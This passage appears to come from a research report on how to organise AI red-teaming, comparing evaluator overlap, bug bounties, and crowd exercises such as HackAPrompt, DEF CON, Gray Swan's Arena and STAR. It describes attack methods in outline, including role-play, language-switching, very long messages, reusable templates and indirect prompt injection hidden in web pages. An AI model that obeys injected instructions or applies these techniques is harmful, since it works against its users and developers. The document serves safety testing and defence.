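Some problems are also harder to notice than others. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators watch the same four videotaped tests. Together the evaluators found 93 problems, of which 20% were found by all four and 46% by only one, so the average evaluator found roughly half. If all the problems had been equally easy to find, we would expect no more than about 9% to be found by all four evaluators and no more than about 35% by only one. The evaluators probably all noticed the same obvious problems, and each also found a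 few obscure ones.

Hertzum and Jacobsen found the effect among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems. In *What you get is what you see*, Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014) asked 19 experienced professionals to analyse recorded tests. The nine who watched sessions with a moderator each reported, on average, 33% of all the problems their group reported. The average was 50% for problems that at least one person rated critical or serious.

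So one specialist is not enough, but novices may still find fewer faults than specialists, because agreement within each group doesn't show which group finds more. Even so, a novice may notice something the other evaluators miss, as happened once in a small comparison of car-rental websites described in MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations*.

How much evaluators overlap also depends on how similar their tasks are. dscout, a research software company, describes a review in which agreement averaged 59% in studies with tighter controls and 17% in studies that left more to the evaluators. In one study where nine teams chose their own approach, 75% of the issues were found by only one team each. These results support the earlier suggestion to give testers separate topics for variety and a shared one for measuring overlap.

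These figures are less reliable than the counts from software inspections because there is no list of a product's true usability problems. False alarms also reduce agreement, since two people are unlikely to report the same one, so some of the variety in their reports may be worthless.

Researchers also have to decide which reports describe the same problem. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators match similar problems, first individually and then in teams, while ten experts matched the same problems independently. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%. Individuals, teams and experts produced evaluator effects of similar size but fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar. Two analysts could therefore report the same amount of redundancy in a red-teaming exercise but disagree about which findings were redundant.

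### Bug bounties and the value of new hunters

In a bug bounty programme, an organisation pays outsiders who report security faults in its systems. Bounties resemble public red-teaming competitions more than inspections do, because many strangers work separately, for money, to try to break a system.

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied how a bug hunter's prospects change with each fault found, using 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a website that hosts bounties for many organisations. Within a programme, a hunter's chance of finding a k-th fault fell in proportion to k^−1.85, or by about 72% each time k doubled. Total rewards rose in proportion to k^1.40, so the expected payoff still fell by about 27% with each doubling.

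Hunters did better by moving between programmes. Across all 35 programmes, their expected payoff rose slightly as they found more faults. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing programme that month.

Maillart and colleagues concluded that each hunter has a particular set of skills and habits that can reveal only so many faults in one system. They recommended recruiting new hunters over trying harder to keep those who had already done well. In their data, programmes with twice as many hunters found about 2.1 times as many faults. But this does not show that doubling the hunters in a given programme would double its findings, because larger systems may have more faults and also attract more hunters.

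Each hunter's yield may also fall because hunters leave for a new programme that offers easier money, even though they could still find faults in the old one. Maillart and colleagues had no data on how long people spent searching, so they could not distinguish this from hunters running out of ideas.

Evidence from Google suggests that experienced hunters can often find more if the reward is high enough. In July 2024, the company raised its maximum reward for faults in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the months before and after the change. Findings in those systems increased by three a month, and findings from exceptionally good reports rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Hunters who had taken part before found a larger share of both after the change.

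The number of newcomers each month barely changed, but a small group of them were much more productive than earlier newcomers. Two Google programmes that had not changed their rewards had no significant increase in valuable findings. This makes the higher rewards a likely cause, although Wang and colleagues can't rule out other changes at the same time. An organiser who wants new findings may therefore gain more from a few very capable newcomers than from many new sign-ups.

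Outsiders can also complement a company's own testers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examined security reports for Firefox and for Chromium, the software on which Google Chrome is based. Internal and external reports differed significantly in the types of weakness and the parts of the browser they concerned. For example, Chromium insiders most often reported errors in the limits of memory buffers, while outsiders most often reported the use of expired pointers. The companies' internal tools, rather than how their staff think, may explain part of the difference.

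### Duplicates and paying the first reporter

Atefi and colleagues also counted how often different people reported the same fault. Duplicates made up 15% of valid reports for Chromium (3,905 of 25,358) and 21% for Firefox (1,262 of 6,066). Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after the original report, which suggests that only a limited number of faults are easy to find. Others may remain hidden for a long time.

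Hunters would probably repeat one another more often than these rates show if developers fixed nothing. Developers fixed 20% of the faults within five days, and nobody could find those faults in the current version afterward. In a red-teaming competition where the model stays the same for a month, entrants can keep finding the same fault until the end.

Bounty programmes typically pay only the first person to report a fault. This gives hunters a reason to avoid popular targets, but those who don't know what others have reported may still spend a week on a fault that somebody else has already submitted.

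Paying only the first reporter also encourages people to rush. According to *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020), early reports often lack essential details, and a later, more useful report counts as a duplicate. Ordinary bug trackers instead encourage people to reproduce one another's reports. None of this evidence compares programmes that pay only the first reporter with otherwise similar ones that pay several, so the effect of the payment rule on duplication remains uncertain.

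AI has made checking reports a larger part of the work. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) examined 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects. Reports were more often valid when people had used AI to reproduce or diagnose a fault, but maintainers still had to verify AI-generated claims. The paper cites news that Google halted its open-source bounty programme in October 2026 during a surge of AI spam. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) studies how measures against such spam affect companies' profits. A red team that pays for each report could face the same problem, and more testers would then make it worse.

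### Faults that come and go

Most software faults persist until someone fixes them, and anyone who follows the same steps should see the same result. Because a language model's answers vary, a real fault is harder to tell from a false alarm.

Suppose the television assistant from the earlier examples reveals an ending in 10% of its replies to a certain question. One tester sees this happen, and three colleagues each try the question once. There is a 73% chance that none of the three will see it, in which case the team may discard a real fault. If the colleagues try the question 30 times in total, the chance of seeing it at least once rises to 96%. The benefit of using meetings to remove false alarms therefore carries over to red-teaming only if the team repeats attacks often enough.

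This variation also makes overlap harder to interpret. Two testers may send the same attack and get different results, so their lists of findings can differ even when they had the same ideas. An organiser who wants to know whether testers think alike should compare all their attacks, including the unsuccessful ones.

Testers may also disagree about whether a reply is harmful. Usability research is a better guide here than software inspection, because its evaluators also disagree about severity. In the study by Hertzum and colleagues, 24% of the problems that several people reported in moderated sessions were rated critical by one person and minor by another. In unmoderated sessions, the figure was 30%. If a red team meets to settle such disagreements, the majority may dismiss a harm that only one member recognises.

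### Appointed and sincere dissenters

Groups often try to protect minority views by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the group regardless of his or her own beliefs. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared this with sincere disagreement in two 2001 papers. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, a person who really disagreed prompted more and better solutions than any of three versions of the appointed role. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, sincere disagreement led to more original thoughts, while an appointed advocate tended to make people think of more reasons for their existing view.

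A plausible explanation is that people take an argument less seriously when they know the speaker is playing a part. Appointing an advocate may still be better than having no dissent at all. The experiments measured people's thoughts and solutions, not how many faults a team found, so they are weaker evidence about red-teaming than the inspection studies.

Red-teamers argue against the model, but they may agree too quickly with one another about what is harmful or which attacks are worth trying. An organiser can look for sincere disagreement, which can't be assigned, by asking testers to judge each finding in writing before they meet. If two of six testers judge a reply harmful, they can explain why before the other four speak.

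## Records of large crowd exercises

Software inspections and bug bounties are only partial stand-ins for red-teaming. Several organisers have published counts from red-teaming exercises with hundreds or thousands of testers, and some have also released the attacks. These records can't be used to calculate coverage, but they can show how unevenly the work is spread among testers and how often testers repeat an attack.

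### Anthropic's crowd task

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest record of a large crowd exercise and one of the oldest. It describes the red-teaming task that Anthropic ran between November 2021 and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Some of the models had little or no safety training, so the success rates are out of date, but the crowd's behaviour is still worth studying because the paper describes it in unusual detail.

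Anthropic recruited 324 people in the United States, 307 through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork, websites for paid online work. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour. Before each conversation, testers wrote a short description of the attack they planned. After each message, they saw two replies and chose the more harmful one. This gave them two chances to get a harmful reply and gave Anthropic data for training safer models. At the end, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

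The crowd made 38,961 attacks. About 50 people made roughly 80% of them, an average of more than 600 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. If people tend to stay close to their own earlier ideas, the collection depends heavily on what those 50 people thought of.

Some workers wrote one sentence with blanks and sent it repeatedly with different words filled in. Ganguli and colleagues call these attacks low-quality and acknowledge in their notes on the published data that many are redundant.

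Testers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. To check these ratings, Anthropic asked three other people to review each of 1,000 attacks. Agreement among all four raters, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to a yes-or-no judgement, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original tester. The reviewers shared a chat channel where staff encouraged them to post interesting dialogues, so these figures may overstate how well independent judges would agree.

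The reviewers also labelled each attack with up to two of 20 topics. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common, but many attacks were labelled "Other". Ganguli and colleagues concluded that a fixed list was unlikely to cover everything. Two attacks labelled "Other" may have nothing in common, yet a coverage figure based on the list would count them as one type.

### What the crowd missed

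Anthropic's researchers reported two gaps in the collection. They saw no attacks that asked for harmful programs, although the models were trained partly on computer code. The published data also contained no role-play attacks, although staff who tested the models informally found that one type of model would produce offensive output when asked to play a malevolent character.

The crowd's nearly 39,000 attacks missed two fairly simple ideas. The statistical estimates of unfound faults would have been little help, since they predict what more work by the same crowd would find. The staff had the advantage of knowing how the company had trained the models, while crowd workers did not even know which model they were talking to. But this was not a controlled comparison, and staff working alone might have missed much of what the crowd found.

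The task instructions may have contributed to the lack of attacks involving code. Ganguli and colleagues write that they could have mentioned code as a possible target, but preferred to leave people free to be creative. They also suspected that specialists might have thought of it. Some workers asked for dangerous technical instructions, but the researchers could not be sure these workers knew enough to judge the answers.

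Organisers often invite the public because they expect people with different backgrounds to attack models in different ways. KQED quotes Austin Carson, an organiser of the 2023 DEF CON event, making this argument about differences in language and ways of thinking. Anthropic's data cannot be used to test this argument because the company collected the attacks anonymously and could not link them to the survey that 115 of the testers completed about their age, education and other characteristics.

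### Four later exercises

The 2023 event at DEF CON brought in many more people for much less time. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the organisers' summary, which lists 2,244 participants over two and a half days. They tested eight models on 21 topics and held over 17,000 conversations, or about eight per person. ITPro Today reports that they submitted 2,702 attempts for judging.

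HackAPrompt, an online competition in May and June 2023, had a much narrower task. Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) report more than 2,800 entrants in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*. Entrants could work in teams of up to four and practise on a test page before submitting. In almost all of the ten challenges, they had to make a model output one fixed phrase instead of doing its assigned job, so a program could judge success and nobody had to produce anything harmful.

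Adversarial Nibbler, whose first round began in July 2023, tested text-to-image models. Participants searched for prompts that look harmless but produce an unsafe image (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, *Adversarial Nibbler*, 2024). Five trained raters checked each submission. The fourth exercise, the Arena contest of spring 2025, had almost 2,000 participants, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*.

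| Exercise | Testers | Attempts | Share successful | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021–22 | 324 | 38,961 conversations | About 35%, by testers' own ratings | Pay per set of conversations or per hour |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | Over 17,000 conversations, 2,702 submissions | 76% of submissions on faulty maths, 61% on geography, 45% on law | Points, and a graphics processor for winners |
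| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Over 2,800 | 560,161 practice prompts, 41,596 submitted | 7.7% in practice, 83.2% of submitted prompts | $37,500 in prizes, including sponsor credits |
| Adversarial Nibbler, first round, 2023 | 214 | About 12,000 different prompts, 1,518 submissions | About 31% of submissions | Leaderboard and a chance to publish |
| Arena, spring 2025 | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | 3.4% of attempts | $171,800 in prizes |

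The success rates cannot be used to rank the crowds. HackAPrompt's two figures come from the same competition but differ more than tenfold, because people submitted prompts that had already worked in their practice attempts. At DEF CON, some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied models with additional safety filters. The Adversarial Nibbler figure was calculated from the raters' judgements as the share of submissions for which most raters considered the prompt safe but not the image. Counting only the image would have given about 70%.

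None of the exercises had a comparison group that did the same task under different conditions. The Arena's entrants differed from Anthropic's workers in skill, instructions, targets and pay, and they worked three years later, so any of these could explain a difference in results. To separate these effects, an organiser would have to randomly assign testers from one crowd to different instructions or payment rules and have them all attack the same model. Anthropic assigned models to testers at random, so its comparisons between models are sounder than any comparison between these crowds.

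### A few people and many repeats

Participation in Adversarial Nibbler was even more uneven than in Anthropic's task. One participant tried about 7,161 prompts, more than half of the total, and made 37% of the submissions. The median participant tried seven, and 126 of the 214 never submitted anything. To keep one person's habits from dominating the results, Quaye and colleagues repeated their analysis ten times, using random samples of 147 of that person's submissions. Other organisers could do the same before describing what their participants tried as a group.

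HackAPrompt's practice data are anonymous, so they can't show how evenly the prompts were spread across participants, but the second-placed team reported using 22,000 prompts on one model. In the Arena contest, entrants averaged about 900 attempts each, though a few very active people could account for much of that average. DEF CON's short sessions probably made it harder for anyone to dominate.

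Duplication is harder to compare because the organisers counted different things. The first round of Adversarial Nibbler produced 1,518 submissions but only about 1,240 different prompts. Each prompt produced up to 12 images and a tester could submit several of them, which explains much of the repetition. *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), which used data from four rounds, removed duplicates and went from 6,105 prompts to 3,748. This 39% drop doesn't show how often two people independently wrote the same prompt.

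Schulhoff and colleagues found that some HackAPrompt entrants submitted the same text several times and others typed random characters. They published the data without removing these entries. The total of more than 600,000 prompts therefore measures activity, and the number of different ideas must be much smaller.

The analysis of the Arena contest also looked for near-copies. The researchers embedded successful one-message attacks and linked those that were almost identical but targeted different behaviours. Some of the resulting clusters covered at least five behaviours and two models. One template, with only the request changed, succeeded on 45% to 58% of the behaviours tested on three Google models.

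This is valuable evidence for developers that many failures share a cause. But the search covered only pairs of attacks with different targets, so it could not measure how often entrants repeated an attack on the same target. The researchers built a test set from the contest using at most five attacks for each combination of behaviour and model, which left 4,700 attacks, or about 8% of the successes.

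### How pay and prizes steer the search

Feffer and colleagues report that published exercises have offered incentives including fixed pay, prizes, and appeals to make AI safer. Mechanical Turk workers were paid per task, so they could earn more per hour by finishing conversations faster, and Ganguli and colleagues blame this for the template attacks. Anthropic paid its Upwork testers by the hour, so they had no such incentive. The published data show which website each tester came from, so a researcher could check whether hourly workers used fewer templates. The evidence would be weak, though, because only 17 testers came from Upwork and there was no random assignment.

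In HackAPrompt, the scoring rule encouraged people to shorten attacks that already worked. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the score for each successful attack was:

score = difficulty × (10,000 − number of tokens)

The score doubled if the target was ChatGPT. Schulhoff and colleagues wanted short attacks because a developer can block long ones by limiting message length. Entrants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days and never solved the tenth, so after that much of the competition was to write shorter attacks.

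On the ninth challenge, which had a difficulty of 9, an early solution for ChatGPT used 5,019 tokens and scored 89,658 points. The winning team's final version used 227 tokens and would have scored 175,914. Cutting the length nearly doubled the score without defeating another challenge. But it did lead the winners to one new method, which they found while looking for a shorter alternative to their first solution, which needed a very long message. They then cut the new method from about 950 tokens to 227, which improved their score, but the organisers learned little more about the model's weaknesses from it.

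Entrants' choice of models is better evidence that rewards influence what people attack. The organisers expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target, partly because it was the default on the practice page. It received only 10% of the practice prompts, while ChatGPT, where scores counted double, received 49%, and Flan, an open model with its own $2,000 prize, received 41%. The rewards are a likely reason, but Flan was also free to use and some entrants found it easier to fool.

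*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a later contest that offered $200 for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. A rival could "steal" the award with a shorter attack. The organisers wanted to encourage innovation. HackAPrompt suggests that such a prize could do so, but also that entrants would spend much of their time removing words.

The Arena contest of spring 2025 rewarded total successes, speed and the first success against a target. Its organisers used several leaderboards to encourage different strategies. A reward for total successes encourages entrants to reuse a template that works on many targets, whereas a prize for the first success encourages them to try targets that nobody has broken. New behaviours arrived each week, creating more chances to be first. But an entrant could use one good template to be first on several new behaviours, so the prize for first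 successes did not necessarily reward new ideas.

### Paying for novelty

Adversarial Nibbler rewarded variety. For each submission, a participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who judged the prompt safe and the image unsafe. The organisers then multiplied the participant's total by a creativity score based on how much the prompts varied in meaning and in the kinds of failure they caused.

The submissions were still lopsided, with participants labelling 55% of them as sexually explicit and only 2% as hateful. It is impossible to tell whether the creativity score helped, because there was no similar contest without one for comparison. The models may also have produced sexual images much more readily than hateful ones.

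Another weakness of the scoring was that participants earned nothing for finding a new kind of harm unless the raters recognised it. Participants labelled 407 submissions as showing stereotypes or bias, but a majority of the five raters applied that label to only three submissions. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds influence what they see as a stereotype, and note that their raters were probably much less diverse than the participants. Participants who understood the scoring would have had good reason to stick to easily recognised harms such as nudity and blood.

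The 2024 DEF CON event paid for flaws that were missing from the model card, a document describing what a model does well and badly. The winner, Colin Shea-Blymyer, wrote in an account published by CSET that the first attempt used a familiar kind of attack, disguising a forbidden request by switching languages, and earned a bounty. The next day the organisers added a higher reward for substantial flaws, and a conversation with one of them persuaded Shea-Blymyer to look for gaps in the card instead. The card did not mention legal advice, and the model invented laws when asked about them.

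In this case the reward changed what a tester looked for, and the developers added a warning to the card. The judges also shaped the search by asking for 20 different prompts as evidence. Shea-Blymyer produced 12 more, mainly by changing the names of the fictional legal documents. Anthropic's crowd workers had done something similar to finish sooner, but here the repetition showed that the flaw was general. The organisers also began to require English because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. This rule excluded the kind of attack that had earned the first bounty. This is one winner's story, so it can't show how most entrants responded.

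### Signs of copying

Competitors have had many chances to copy one another. HackAPrompt's organisers held office hours on a Discord server with more than 20,000 members. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, the organisers of the 2023 event chose DEF CON partly so that participants could exchange ideas. Neither fact shows how many attacks people copied or whether the exchange helped them.

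The clearest example of ideas spreading comes from HackAPrompt's leaderboard, which showed scores that let entrants work out the length of a rival's attack without seeing the prompt. When a rival submitted a 4,042-token solution, the second-placed team immediately guessed that the attack relied on an extremely long message, according to the team's report. Within a couple of hours the team had a 4,043-token version, which it soon cut to 4,041.

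However, the winning team found the same class of attack through its own experiments with long messages, and the third-placed team also used it. An analyst who saw only the final attacks might conclude that all three teams had copied one source. Schulhoff and colleagues also report that several teams found an attack only two tokens long.

Teams also shared prompts deliberately. The second-placed team collected its attacks on each challenge and tried them on all the others, which produced shorter solutions to two challenges and useful hints for a third. The winners credited their different backgrounds and ways of thinking. These reports show how sharing can help, but they come from successful teams. A comparison between HackAPrompt teams and people who entered alone would be more informative about teamwork.

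Participants sometimes get the same idea from a source outside the competition. OODA Loop lists role-play among the most successful strategies at DEF CON in 2023, about a year after Anthropic's crowd had apparently missed it. Schulhoff and colleagues report that many working attacks were available online by then. DEF CON's visitors may have read about role-play before they arrived, although the models had also changed.

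In a later Arena contest, Dziemian and colleagues gave the models different random names for each participant to stop people from favouring particular models. This should also make tips harder to use, because an entrant who hears that an attack works on a certain model would not know which name that model has on their own screen.

### The Arena in late 2026

Gray Swan now holds contests often enough that participants can reuse attacks that worked in earlier ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of one competition between late 2025 and August 2026. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* records 19 Arena challenges and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations by December 2026.

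The company relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. Entrants tried to hijack software agents by hiding instructions in material the agents read, such as web pages. New scenarios appeared each week until 2 November. Reflection, one of the sponsors, called it the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind to date. The contest could therefore provide a richer record than the 2025 one if Gray Swan publishes how many people took part and how their attacks overlapped.

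The best tester on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne who was good at fooling chatbots. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacks on agents require much more technical skill, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to attempt them. The Arena's Discord channel still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked to keep people engaged. A large membership may therefore include only a small group of active testers, as it did in Anthropic's task.

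Gray Swan has added practice challenges for beginners, training certificates and a way for top performers to join its paid testing work with AI companies. These could bring in people who would otherwise lack the skills. They could also make testers more alike, if everyone learns from the same exercises and competes on the same leaderboard.

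## Tests of what red-teamers are told and shown

The large crowd exercises differed in too many ways to show how much their instructions mattered. Feffer and colleagues tested this by varying only the instructions. Their attackers were language models, though, so the results are indirect evidence about people.

### Forty-five sets of instructions

The experiment started with instructions that five organisations had written for human testers:

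| Source | Words | Examples | Definitions of harm | Original testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 169 | Yes | No | Crowd workers |
| Meta | 138 | No | Yes | Crowd workers |
| KAIST, a Korean university | 73 | No | No | People with experience of regional stereotypes |
| Gray Swan | 159 | No | No | Security professionals |
| UK AI Security Institute | 373 | Yes | Yes | Competition entrants |

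A language model rewrote each of the five texts nine times, once for each combination of three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, making 45 versions. The kinds of harm were physical harm, psychological harm, and loss of autonomy, which means losing control over one's decisions or work. The lowest level of detail named only the broad kind of harm, such as physical harm. The middle level named a narrower kind, such as loss of life, and the highest added one example of a harmful request.

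The same language model then followed each version to write 100 attacks. The first drafts did not work, so a program refined them in several rounds. Feffer and colleagues tried the attacks on five models that anyone can download. Of the 22,500 resulting attacks, 20,812 gave valid results. Another model scored the replies from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| Kind of harm | Broad kind named | Narrower kind named | Narrower kind plus an example |
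|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

More detail about the target harm did not reliably help. On one well-guarded model, attacks aimed at physical harm in general succeeded 13.9% of the time, compared with about 5% at the two more detailed levels. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm made the model more likely to refuse. Success also varied with the length of the instructions, at 18.0% for short ones, 14.9% for medium and 19.2% for long.

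Feffer and colleagues estimated that the odds of success typically shifted by a factor of 1.24 from one kind of harm to another and by a factor of 1.31 from one target model to another. Shifts of that size would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. They conclude that the choice of what to look for matters nearly as much as the choice of model.

That conclusion depends heavily on which models the researchers compared. When they added a more advanced commercial model, which resisted far more attacks, the typical shift between models grew from 1.31 to about 5.7. It is safer to conclude that a low success rate partly reflects the instructions, so organisers should publish the instructions with the results.

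### Examples and definitions

Attacks based on instructions with examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for instructions without them. Instructions that defined harm had a lower success rate than those that didn't (15.1% compared with 18.7%). But the experimenters did not assign examples or definitions at random. These were features of the original texts, so the comparison is between two texts and three others.

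Those texts differed in many other ways. Gray Swan wrote its instructions for professionals attacking computer systems. When the instructions were rewritten for psychological harm, they led to attacks that asked a chatbot to search an email system for certain words. KAIST gave its testers cards with strategy hints, but the text given to the attacking model had only a placeholder in their place. Both texts were in the group without examples, and either problem could have lowered that group's success rate.

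Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the texts may explain part of these results. When they repeated the experiment with a stronger attacking model, examples and definitions had effects in the same direction, but these were statistically significant only when the analysis did not control for other differences between the texts.

Comparing the top two levels of detail gives a cleaner test, because they differed only in the added example. Adding it raised success by almost seven percentage points for psychological harm but lowered it by nearly four for loss of autonomy. The example named something to ask for rather than a way of asking, so a sample attack might have a different effect.

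### More successes, fewer faults

Even if examples raise the success rate, they could reduce the number of different faults that testers find. A sample attack that works gives testers a pattern to copy, so more of their attempts succeed. It also gives them all the same starting point, which can lead to fixation.

Suppose testers who have seen no example send 100 attacks to the television assistant, and 14 succeed, revealing seven faults. A second group sees a sample attack first and also sends 100. Seventy of these imitate the sample, and 18 of the 70 succeed, all through the same fault. Of the other 30, four succeed and reveal three more faults. The second group has a higher success rate than the first (22% versus 14%) but finds fewer faults (four versus seven).

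Feffer and colleagues did not count distinct faults or measure how varied the attacks were, so their data can't show whether this happened. Their published samples do include exact repeats. Two of three first-draft attacks from one version of Meta's instructions were the same sentence.

They also give an example of how instructions can shape attacks even when the target stays the same. Two versions of the instructions asked for the same kind of psychological harm. The one adapted from Gray Swan's text led to an attack that asked the chatbot to play a forum moderator with a monitoring tool, while the one adapted from Anthropic's led to an attack that asked it to play a therapist speaking to a client. The researchers picked this single pair as an illustration, but it suggests that an organiser could get more varied attacks by giving testers differently worded instructions.

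### Examples that reappear in people's work

Better evidence that people copy examples comes from a related task, in which researchers pay crowd workers to write questions that test how well language models understand text. The instructions usually include several sample questions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 collections of such questions. For each collection, they found the most common word pattern in the sample questions and searched for it in the questions the workers wrote.

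On average, 73% of the sample questions and about 61% of the collected questions followed the main pattern. In one collection about the duration of events, all three sample questions began with "how long did", and 88% of the collected questions had a similar form. People could have asked the same thing in other ways, such as "for how much time".

Longer lists of samples did not solve the problem. In five of the collections, the crowd's questions followed the pattern more often than the samples did, and these five had relatively many samples. A long list of mostly similar samples may make the pattern more obvious.

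These figures alone don't prove copying, because the task itself might lead people to write such questions. Parmar and colleagues therefore asked graduate students to write questions for two of the collections, with and without seeing samples:

| Type of question | Samples shown | Share following the main pattern | Different patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration of events | Yes | 68% | 4 |
| Duration of events | No | 38% | 10 |
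| What a word or phrase refers to | Yes | 32% | 5 |
| What a word or phrase refers to | No | 8% | 9 |

Only ten people took part, but the differences are large and match those in the much bigger collections. The main uncertainty is whether the result applies to attacks. The researchers counted patterns of words, and two attacks with different wording can rely on the same idea. Question writers also don't see whether their questions fool a model, while red-teamers have a reason to drop a copied attack that keeps failing and to continue with one that keeps succeeding.

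Narrow collections can also make a model look better than it is. When Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed the main pattern, the smaller models averaged 56 out of 100 on test questions with the pattern and 42 on those without it. By the same reasoning, a developer who uses attacks modelled on one sample both to repair a chatbot and to retest it could easily overestimate how well the repair worked.

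Parmar and colleagues suggest keeping a growing pool of varied examples and showing each worker a different random selection. A red team could do the same with sample attacks.

### Giving each tester a different task

An organiser can also vary the task. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) describes an exercise at Google DeepMind in which a program generated new instructions for every conversation. In January 2024, 225 people held 8,360 conversations with one of the company's models. They were paid for their time, so they gained nothing by rushing.

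The program filled in a template with randomly chosen instructions for the tester: which rule of the safety policy to make the model break, how aggressively to attack, and what kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the program also chose the group to target, by race, gender or both. Testers picked their own topic but had to commit to it before they began.

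Under such instructions, one tester might have to get the television assistant to reveal a character's death by asking gentle questions while pretending to choose something to watch. Another might have to get a murderer's name by asking aggressively while pretending to write a quiz. The testers don't have to think of new starting points, and they can't spend the whole day on a favourite trick.

The method spread the attacks fairly evenly over the chosen groups. Non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men were exceptions because the organisers could not recruit enough of them to judge the conversations.

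Random combinations also let the researchers look for faults that affect only some of them. Overall, the model was no more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped output about one race or gender than another, but it was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Separate tests of race and gender would have missed this. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. An organiser who crosses ten rules with eight groups and wants 50 conversations for each combination needs 4,000 conversations.

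### Did random instructions widen coverage?

Weidinger and colleagues compared their conversations with those from Anthropic's crowd task and the 2023 DEF CON event, and with ordinary conversations in which users had flagged a problem. They took up to 4,000 from each source and used a program to sort them by meaning into 20 clusters, which reviewers then labelled. Six of the clusters show how different the sources were:

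| Cluster | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Maths | Under 1% | 9% | Under 1% | 2% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | Under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Image analysis and software | Under 1% | Under 1% | None | 13% |

STAR's testers clearly concentrated on what the organisers had asked for, but that does not mean their conversations were more varied. In the full counts, two randomly chosen STAR conversations had a 14% chance of being in the same cluster, compared with 12% for Anthropic and 10% for DEF CON. A perfectly even spread would give 5%. The paper describes STAR's clustering as low in one passage and as similar to the other exercises' in another, and the counts support the second description.

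Weidinger and colleagues argue that open-ended instructions therefore provide no broader coverage than detailed ones, and that detailed ones give the organiser more control. The claim about control is well supported, but the claim about coverage is less certain because the exercises used different people, models and targets, and the style of a model's replies can affect how a program groups them. The other two exercises also gave some guidance. DEF CON gave visitors a list of topics, which included faulty maths. Anthropic's largest cluster matches one of the example topics in its open-ended instructions, asking for help with something illegal.

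Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the conversations that ordinary users flagged, but at most about 1% of those in any of the three red-teaming exercises. Some of this gap is understandable, since users may flag an answer because it is useless rather than harmful, and STAR's testers could not upload files. But random instructions can only spread testers across the possibilities on a list, so if the list omits everyday advice, the exercise will omit it too, however evenly the testers are spread.

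Detailed instructions also demand more of testers. Weidinger and colleagues used no more than five variables because people can keep only so many in mind. They warn that such constraints may make it harder for specialists to use their expertise, and suggest giving specialists the instructions as starting points instead of requirements.

### Who attacks and who judges

STAR also tested whether it matters if participants belong to the group under attack. The organisers assigned half of the attacks on each group to members of that group and half to other people. They expected members to know the relevant stereotypes better, but found no significant difference in success rates. The two sets of testers may still have tried different attacks, which a comparison of success rates would not show.

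Group membership made more difference to how annotators judged the conversations. Annotators from the targeted group judged that the model had broken the rule in 45% of conversations. For other annotators, the paper gives 30% in its text and 39% in a table. The higher figure fits better with the separate results for hate speech and stereotypes, where other annotators found violations in 41% of conversations in both cases. Members of the targeted group found violations in 50% of conversations for hate speech and 44% for stereotypes, and only the difference for hate speech is statistically significant.

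The written explanations suggest that the two sides noticed different things. Members of the group more often objected to indirect references and to supposedly positive stereotypes. Other annotators seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark, even if it had not agreed with it. An organiser who relies on only one kind of annotator may therefore miss some faults.

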